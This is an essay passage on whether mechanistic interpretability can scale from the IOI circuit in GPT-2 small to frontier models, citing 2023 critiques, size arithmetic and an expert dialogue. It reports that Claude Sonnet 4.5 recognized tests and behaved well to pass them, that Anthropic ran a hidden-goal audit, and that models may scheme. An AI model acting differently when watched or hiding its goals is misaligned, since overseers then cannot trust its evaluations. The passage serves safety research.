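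Nanda had mostly given up hope that researchers could understand a model thoroughly enough to guarantee that it was not deceptive. He did not expect any other method to offer that guarantee either, and compared it to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. He had once thought the field had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now thought it had a high chance of being a medium one.

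He still believed that researchers can learn useful things from a model's internals. One of his favorite examples was an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most of the teams succeeded, and the fastest had access to a sparse autoencoder.

His team at Google DeepMind announced a matching change of direction around the start of December 2025. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for testing interpretability research on objective tasks tied to specific safety goals. The team's main example, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, concerns Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first showed no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers derived a direction in its internal activity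 from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it to make the model less aware that it was being tested. Its rate of misaligned behavior then rose to about 8%. The researchers did this without a circuit and with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

The DeepMind team describes near-complete reverse engineering as still "far out of reach", but does not rule it out and thinks some researchers should keep trying. The obstacles it lists include models packing many overlapping features into the same space, the errors that remain when researchers try to separate those features, and the growing use of long reasoning and outside tools. Another is self-repair, which makes knockout results hard to interpret and which Nanda had first seen in the IOI paper.

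## How 2023 writers cited the circuit as evidence that frontier models could not be analysed

Wang and colleagues themselves made one of the critics' main points, writing that GPT-2 small is "orders of magnitude away" from the best language models in parameter count and calling scaling up the approach a future challenge. During 2023, other writers used the circuit's 26 heads to show how far the field still had to go. Few claimed outright that nobody could ever analyze a model like GPT-4. Their objections concerned how much work a single explanation took, how many behaviors were left to explain, and how much of a model's performance the explanations covered. These are separate problems, and the IOI circuit is better evidence on some than on others.

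### What the critics said about the circuit

In February 2023 one critic of the field listed the IOI paper among studies of convenient problems that experts had worked out by hand. The critic granted that GPT-2 small is a real model and praised the knockout tests, but thought the sentences were too restricted to represent the problems that matter. The description of the task is fair, since researchers still choose IOI for its convenience. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi picked it in 2026 partly because the right answer is a single token and the prompts vary in controlled ways.

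In July, Lieberum and colleagues cited the circuit as an example of work on models far from the state of the art, and gave this as their reason for studying Chinchilla. They also complained that earlier studies had traced which parts of a model matter and how information flows between them, but had paid less attention to what that information is. Without knowing that, a researcher can't predict what a circuit will do with unfamiliar inputs. They treated both as problems to work on and made some progress on each.

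On 17 August, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) published the broadest attack, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which considered the ways interpretability might make AI safer and rejected most of them. He taught AI safety courses and regretted having steered so many students toward the field.

He reproduced the IOI paper's circuit diagram and listed the analysis's limits. Understanding the circuit and the method would take a three-hour video. The analysis covers one token, makes many simplifications and applies only to GPT-2 small. It explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it considers either name. His other example was a Redwood analysis of a two-layer model that, after four rounds of refinement, recovered 86% of the model's performance. It worried him that reverse engineering was already so hard in what he considered toy examples.

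These points are accurate but do not all matter equally. The length of the three-hour video reflects how long the result takes to learn, and plenty of well-understood science takes longer. The restriction to one token matters less than it sounds because a language model writes one token at a time, although a long answer contains hundreds of such choices. The work does not explain why the model expects a name, which is a bigger gap, though the team left that question out deliberately.

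Some researchers hoped to check whether a model was deceiving people by examining parts of it more or less at random. Charbel-Raphaël also asked how reverse-engineering a circuit like IOI would help with that, and wrote that he still did not see how anyone would audit GPT-4 this way. His objection is about relevance, so it would still apply if researchers could explain such circuits in GPT-4 quickly.

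Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, strongly disagreed in the comments. He wrote that big breakthroughs open up uses that are very hard to imagine beforehand. His examples were electricity before anyone knew how it worked and Galileo trying to justify astronomy by its practical value. He thought that interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this was reason enough to do it. But he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it.

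Ngo defends doing the research well, but he gives no reason to expect that the methods behind the IOI circuit will work on a frontier model. Many lines of basic research never prove useful, and he picked two that did. Abram Demski replied more simply that much of the post amounted to calling existing work unimpressive, and that researchers could do better work.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Chinchilla study, took a position between them. He had become somewhat less excited about analyzing circuits for algorithmic tasks by hand, because such projects kept reusing well-tested techniques and did little to extend what the field could do. He still thought researchers could learn general facts about language models from them, for example that a model often has several algorithms of different strengths for the same task.

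Charbel-Raphaël reviewed his post around the start of 2025. He wrote that he had been too confident and that sparse autoencoders had worked much better than he expected. This gives Ngo's argument some support. But he saw little progress in reverse engineering, and thought IOI was still roughly the most interesting circuit found in a language model. Anthropic published its attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku a few months later.

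Léo Dana, a trainee in a 2023 research program, argued in *On Interpretability's Robustness* that interpretability results have the same weakness as the models they describe, since nobody can prove that they will hold on new inputs. The post opens with the question "Would you trust the IOI circuit?" but does not discuss the circuit further. Its examples of unreliable tools include saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter to an image classifier but can fail after harmless changes to the image.

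Dana's post recommends starting with a simple result, then testing its robustness while other researchers extend the method to complex circuits, and finally combining the two. It does not conclude that frontier models cannot be analysed. Later tests support the list of heads better than the three-step procedure or the 87% score. The heads are therefore a better basis than the percentage for using the circuit to argue that GPT-4 can or cannot be analysed.

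### How much larger the larger models are

Chinchilla is a better test than GPT-4 of the argument that frontier models are too large to analyse, because its dimensions are public and researchers have tried circuit analysis on it.

| | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 million | 70 billion | 598 |
| Layers | 12 | 80 | 6.7 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 5,120 | 36 |
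| Pairs of heads in different layers | 9,504 | 12,943,360 | 1,362 |

The last row gives the number of possible direct connections between heads. It includes only pairs of heads in different layers, because heads in the same layer cannot feed each other. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers with 12 × 12 pairs of heads in each, and Chinchilla has 3,160 pairs of layers with 64 × 64 in each.

Depending on the row, Chinchilla is 36 times or more than 1,300 times as hard to analyze. The amount of computation depends on both the number of heads and the number of parameters. Testing every head by path patching takes 36 times as many runs, and each run takes about 598 times as much computation if computation is proportional to parameters, so the total is roughly 21,000 times as much for the same number of sentences. But researchers can avoid most of it by calculating all the direct effects together,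 as Lieberum and colleagues did.

Human labor depends more on how many parts matter and how hard each is to interpret. If a behavior in Chinchilla involved the same 18% of heads as IOI does in GPT-2 small, researchers would have about 920 heads to explain. The Chinchilla study found that 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for most of the direct effect on the answer. In the IOI circuit, 13 heads write to the output, counting the backups and the negative heads. The comparison is rough, because the tasks and cutoffs differ and Chinchilla's list includes MLPs. Still, Chinchilla had about two and a half times as many heads to interpret at the output as GPT-2 small, though it has 36 times as many heads in total.

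The parts were harder to interpret, though, because their behaviour was messier, and a count of heads or parameters does not measure that. The Chinchilla study is therefore evidence against the argument that being hundreds of times larger is enough to make a model impossible to analyse, but it doesn't show that anyone could complete the analysis.

Nobody outside OpenAI could do this arithmetic for GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) gives "no further details about the architecture (including model size)" and omits the hardware, the training compute and how OpenAI built the dataset. The company cited competition and the safety implications of large models. It said it planned to give more technical details to third parties who could advise it on whether to publish them.

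Outsiders could only guess at GPT-4's size. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used OpenAI's published scaling curve to estimate about 17 trillion parameters. A model that large would have needed about 28 trillion tokens of training text, some 60 times what was available for GPT-3, so the paper instead assumed that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. That gave a base model of about 1.1 trillion parameters. GPT-4 would be about 9,400 times the size of GPT-2 small by the lower estimate and about 145,000 times by the higher one.

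OpenAI also kept GPT-4's weights private. Knockouts and patching require access to a model's internals, so outside researchers could not have run the IOI experiments on GPT-4 in 2023, however well the methods scaled. This lack of access was enough to prevent them from analyzing GPT-4, regardless of the IOI results.

The same report contains some evidence on how well small models predict the behavior of large ones. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, its average error in predicting the next token, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Individual abilities changed less regularly with scale. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. If a behavior can change direction with scale, the mechanism behind it may change too, as the negative heads did between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium.

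### The labor for one behavior and the number of behaviors

The IOI work gives a rough estimate of the labor needed to explain one behavior, and the Chinchilla study gives one for part of a behavior. Two projects with different aims can't show how that labor grows with model size.

Critics and defenders also disagreed less about labor-intensive analysis than the early complaints suggest. Nanda had told AXRP that the aim was to understand one trained model, even if it took a lot of time and effort. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the most demanding critics, wrote under Charbel-Raphaël's post that the field would be much closer to success if it could explain randomly chosen parts of models reasonably well, even if doing so was extremely labor intensive. He objected that researchers chose which parts to explain, and that their explanations still performed worse than much smaller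 models.

The February critic thought the answer was to automate the invention of explanations. One reply argued that full automation was unnecessary as long as human labor grew much more slowly than the network, for example with the logarithm of its size. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and GPT-2 small has 117 million, so explaining Chinchilla would take about 1.34 times as much work if labor grew with the logarithm of the parameter count, and 598 times as much if it grew in proportion to the count.

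Charbel-Raphaël also distrusted automating interpretability because an AI system able to interpret other advanced systems might already be dangerous, and he did not want civilization's survival to depend on that approach. He later became somewhat more sympathetic to it because the automated discovery of features in Claude did not seem very dangerous to him.

The IOI circuit is a poor test of automation now that descriptions of it are in models' training data, even though models don't always reproduce them correctly. When Haklay and colleagues asked GPT-5 to describe the circuit, its answer wrongly credited the work to Anthropic. It also described the S-inhibition heads as lowering the subject's score at the last position, when they actually steer the name movers' attention.

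Even if each explanation took less work, researchers would still not know how many they needed. In October 2023, Merullo and colleagues recorded a "common criticism" that each circuit is specific to its task and so cannot help anyone understand the model at a higher level. They responded by showing that the circuits for IOI and Colored Objects overlap. If circuits share parts, explaining the hundredth behavior should take less work than explaining the first, but the overlap nearly disappeared on less similar tasks.

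Wang and colleagues explained one behavior and did not try to list the rest, so the original circuit doesn't show how many there are. There is also no agreed way to count them. "Choosing the name that occurs once" could be one behavior, or part of a larger one such as avoiding repetition.

Greenblatt avoided the problem by estimating the length of a complete explanation instead. He guessed that human concepts would allow an explanation to be at most about 1,000 times shorter than the model, measured in bits. For a model with a trillion parameters, that gives at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages:

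10¹² bits ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 bits per word = 10⁸ words

The calculation uses one bit per parameter, though models usually use 16 or more, so the true figure could be much higher. At the same rate, a full explanation of GPT-2 small would take about 12,000 words, or 23 pages. The IOI paper takes about a dozen pages, before its appendices, to partly explain a single behavior. Either later explanations would have to be far more concise, or 200,000 pages is much too low for a GPT-4-class model.

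A library of that size would be useless to someone reading it from start to finish. Greenblatt also required that people be able to query it to answer questions they care about. He saw no obviously easier way for mechanistic interpretability to compete with simpler methods at establishing whether a model was secretly pursuing its own goals.

### The argument that 99% is the minimum

The argument that bears most directly on GPT-4 comes from the dialogue of 1 December 2023, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Nanda defended the field against Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, and Oliver Habryka moderated. Shlegeris, who had co-written the IOI paper, said that, as far as he knew, no interpretability work had ever succeeded by his definition on a model trained on a real task, a judgement that presumably covered his own work on the circuit.

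The argument uses a common measure of how much an explanation covers. Researchers replace part of a model, or all of it, with what the explanation says it does, and see how much worse the predictions become:

share explained = (baseline loss − loss with the explanation) / (baseline loss − model's loss)

Shlegeris pointed out that GPT-2 small already closes most of the performance gap between a crude baseline, such as predicting each word from how common it is, and GPT-4. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score very high without explaining anything that makes it more capable than a model from 2019.

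The losses in this table are invented to illustrate the point.

| Source of predictions | Loss | Share of GPT-4's performance |
|---|---|---|
| Crude word statistics | 5.00 | 0% |
| GPT-2 small | 2.30 | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.06 | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 2.00 | 100% |

With these numbers, an explanation of GPT-4 that covers 90% of its performance predicts text no better than GPT-2 small. Greenblatt estimated that anything below about 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. He worried that an explanation covering 90% would describe only abilities that posed no safety concern. He put the threshold for large models at about 99%. Shlegeris thought the standard might be even higher, at "many nines of reliability".

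A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in ability. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam and GPT-3.5 around the 10th. On MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark used in the Chinchilla study, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. The 98% figure is itself uncertain. Greenblatt said he should double-check his numbers, and outsiders had little to check them against because the loss curve in OpenAI's report covers the company's own code, not web text.

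Greenblatt had made a related argument under Charbel-Raphaël's post, using training compute instead of a comparison with GPT-3.5. An explanation that captured 90% of what training had put into a model should allow someone to build a model as good as one trained with 90% of the compute. He thought this would require explaining well over 99% of the loss. The reason is that returns to compute diminish. OpenAI fitted its models' loss with

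L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is the training compute, c is a part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and b is negative. Suppose that b is −0.05, and that GPT-4's loss of 2.00 in the table consists of 1.00 that depends on compute and 1.00 that doesn't. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss of about 2.12, which is still 96% of the way from the baseline to GPT-4. With 90% of the compute, the loss would be about 2.005, or 99.8% of the way. On these assumptions, an explanation that covers 96% of the loss captures only as much as a tenth of the training compute would buy.

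### Nanda's replies

Nanda called the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but did not accept the threshold. He argued that most of the difference that matters for safety comes from "a few crucial places" where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere. Researchers could then study those places and ignore much of the rest. He thought a paper on how models improve with scale had found this pattern, though in much smaller models.

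OpenAI's exam results fit his view fairly well, because the improvement was very uneven.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus BC (out of 5) | 1 | 4 |
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AP English Language (out of 5) | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 10 mathematics (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |

Whole exams are a coarse test of Nanda's claim, which concerns individual predictions. A high score on the bar exam may depend on thousands of facts and skills, and even an improvement concentrated in a few subjects can involve many mechanisms.

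Greenblatt's and Nanda's positions are closer than they look. Greenblatt accepted that an explanation scoring below 99% might include what is special about GPT-4, but argued that researchers couldn't tell from the score whether it did. If Nanda is right about the crucial places, the average loss is a poor measure of progress, and researchers need a way to find those places and test their explanations there.

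Nanda suggested measuring the share of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 instead. Shlegeris answered that this only rescales the same number. In the invented table, GPT-2 small is at 90%, so an explanation that covers 98% of GPT-4's performance covers

(98 − 90) / (100 − 90) = 80%

of the difference between the two models. The new number makes the missing part easier to see, but someone still has to decide how high it must be.

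Nanda also suspected that some of the lost performance comes from "clumsiness in our ablations" rather than gaps in the explanation. A knockout puts a model into a state that never occurs in normal use, and can disturb the final rescaling or the balance between heads that normally cancel each other. Shlegeris asked why anyone should assume the ablations were at fault when the explanation might be wrong. Greenblatt was open in principle to retraining the rest of the model around an explanation, which might remove some of the disturbance.

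The IOI circuit offers evidence for both sides of that exchange. Its score depends heavily on the knockout method, and it failed the hardest completeness test. With current methods, a difference between 97% and 99% on such a test would mean little unless researchers first agreed how to run it.

Nanda said he would be notably less optimistic if he became convinced that a score of 99% was necessary. He expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" interacting in complicated ways, which would make such a score very hard to reach. His best example of a well-explained component was the copy suppression head, at 77%. He gave 30–40% for a more specific explanation of the head, and Shlegeris did not regard that as complete.

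### Why 87% on this task is not 87% of GPT-2 small

The circuit's 87% and Greenblatt's 99% standard measure different things. Greenblatt's standard refers to the share of a model's performance on ordinary text, across everything the model can do. The IOI figure is the share of an average preference for one name over another, on sentences from 15 templates. Wang and colleagues did not test how well GPT-2 small would predict ordinary text with only the circuit's heads working normally.

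A better score on IOI also wouldn't bring the field closer to explaining what is special about GPT-4. GPT-2 small already prefers the right name in 99.3% of the sentences, so even a perfect account of how GPT-4 does the task would only explain an ability that the smaller model had in 2019. Greenblatt feared that researchers would collect results of this kind.

A high percentage can be misleading even for a single behavior. The naive circuit of 13 heads scored about 97% but was a worse explanation than the full circuit. Shlegeris argued in the dialogue, and Nanda agreed, that a small set of heads that reproduces a behavior is not yet an explanation, because someone still has to describe correctly what the heads do.

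Shlegeris proposed a test that would address the comparison with GPT-4 more directly. Researchers would choose a task on which a large model is much better than a small one, explain how the large model does it, and add that explanation to the small model. If the small model then got 80% of the way to the large one's performance, the explanation would have to contain something that the small model lacked.

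Nanda considered hard multiple-choice questions, because small models fail at them, and thought of looking for a circuit that preserved 80% of the large model's advantage. Greenblatt doubted that this was feasible and thought it much harder than any previous interpretability work. Nanda saw a problem too, because factual knowledge is probably spread across many MLP layers. Studying one pair of prompts would avoid some of this problem but add noise. His example was IOI, where a model may favor "John" over "Mary" because John is the more common name. Averaging over many sentences hides such effects, which is partly why the IOI circuit looks fairly clean.

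In the comments, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, called 99% a reasonable everyday standard and wanted researchers to keep investigating whatever their explanations left out until they reached it. Shah replied that this had been tried, and that a circuit has to include a large fraction of the model to recover 99% of the performance, even for one piece of behavior. He guessed that this is because models are messy, while Wentworth blamed primitive methods.

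### Whether a partial explanation could be enough

Habryka hoped for something less ambitious than full reverse engineering. For example, researchers might ask a model an innocent-looking question related to escaping human control and see neurons associated with murder and deception become active. He acknowledged that this would miss most kinds of deception, but thought it could serve as a warning sign and give researchers cases to study.

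Shlegeris expected simpler methods, such as asking the model questions, to find the same evidence more easily. Greenblatt preferred to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect murder and deception. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious first thing to try, though he would trust a sparse autoencoder feature somewhat more if he could find one. None of these methods requires tracing a circuit from input to output, so the limits of the IOI work are little evidence against them.

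Proving that a model is safe is much harder than finding a warning sign. Greenblatt argued that unexplained parts of a model could always contain scheming, in which the model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. A complete explanation might not rule it out either, because a huge program can behave unexpectedly even if each of its pieces makes sense. He thought mechanistic interpretability was unlikely to lower his odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten, even if the field did well. A tenfold reduction in the odds would still leave a 20% probability of scheming at about 2.4%.

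Nanda was also fairly pessimistic about listing every feature in a model to prove that none is deceptive, which he thought would need a standard like 99.9%. Shah shared that pessimism but was still hopeful about interpretability, because he was not convinced that research had to reach 99% to be useful.
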